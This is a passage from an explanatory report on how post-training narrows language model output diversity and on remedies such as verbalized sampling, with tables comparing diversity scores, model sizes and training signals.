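The method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by an automatic measure. Thirty people per task also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

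| Task | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for several at once, and the probabilities added little. An independent comparison in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found a similar result for simple questions with many correct answers. When models could give up to 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 92% of the possible answers if asked for all of them, and 94% with verbalized sampling. GPT-4o covered 93% and 87%, respectively. The probabilities seem more useful for poems and stories, where nobody could list all the good answers.

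The method lowered quality somewhat, mostly in smaller models. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones, and asking them to think before answering improved the quality of their answers. Users can also get less common answers by asking for ones with a probability below some limit, such as 10%.

Verbalized sampling can also make training data more varied. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics questions, had another model solve them, and trained smaller models on the questions and solutions. The smaller models' average test score was 32.8% before this training, 30.6% after training on questions written one at a time, and 36.1% after training on questions from verbalized sampling. A developer who trains on model output could therefore use verbalized sampling to slow the loss of variety from one generation to the next without collecting more human feedback.

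### Does this contradict the Olmo 3 result?

Karouzos and colleagues found that switching off Olmo 3's written reasoning left its answers about as uniform as before, and concluded that developers can't restore variety just by changing how a model is used. Zhang and colleagues' test on Tulu 3, a model with 70 billion parameters, seems to contradict that conclusion. They measured the variety of its poems as the average distance between their embeddings. The base model scored 45.4%. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% when asked for one poem at a time, but about 30% with verbalized sampling, which is two thirds of the base model's score.

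The two results are compatible because the researchers changed different things. Olmo 3 without reasoning still had to give one answer to each request, and it gave a typical one. Verbalized sampling changes the request, so less typical answers become part of a good response. The trained model could evidently still write them. Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion is therefore too strong if it means no prompt can help. But a third of Tulu's variety did not come back, which supports their view that training itself does lasting damage.

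Some of the narrowing also depends on the chat format. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating the user's messages from the model's replies make open-ended answers more alike, even at high temperature. Other losses are harder to undo with a prompt. For example, models trained to favour one cultural value became worse at taking the opposing side on request.

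A prompt also helps only those who use it. If every shop asks for five replies and sends the brisk one, customers will see no more variety than before. Some newer methods build the choice into training instead. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to link different kinds of answers to special tokens. *PRISM* (2026), unrelated to the conversation dataset of the same name, also lets users request variety, and reports that this preserves variety during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

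### Tests on large models and with real people

The evidence for these remedies differs in how large the models were and whether people supplied the judgements. Both differences matter to a company training a leading model.

| Remedy | Largest models tested | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Negatively correlated drafts | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | GPT-4o's choices |
| Split KL penalty | Mistral, 7 billion | human choices for chat, AI labels for mathematics |
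| Diverse Preference Optimization | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | a format rule or a reward model |
| Inverse probability scaling | Gemma 3, 4 billion | automatic checks |
| Imitating human answers | Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | people's survey answers and programs |
| Verbalized sampling | GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | none, since it needs no training |

Verbalized sampling has the strongest case for immediate use because it worked on large commercial models and people confirmed the gain in variety. Those models date from 2025, but the more capable ones gained more, which suggests that the method should still work on their successors. Researchers tested only one of the new objectives here, the split KL penalty, on real human comparisons, but a small language model and a reward model, not people, scored the quality of the answers.

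Community Alignment makes a better test possible. A developer could train a large model on the human choices in Community Alignment, once with ordinary DPO and once with the split penalty, then give both models requests that ten or more people had judged. If 60% of the people who judged a request preferred one kind of answer, the developer could measure how often each model gave that kind and ask new raters whether the less common answers were any good.
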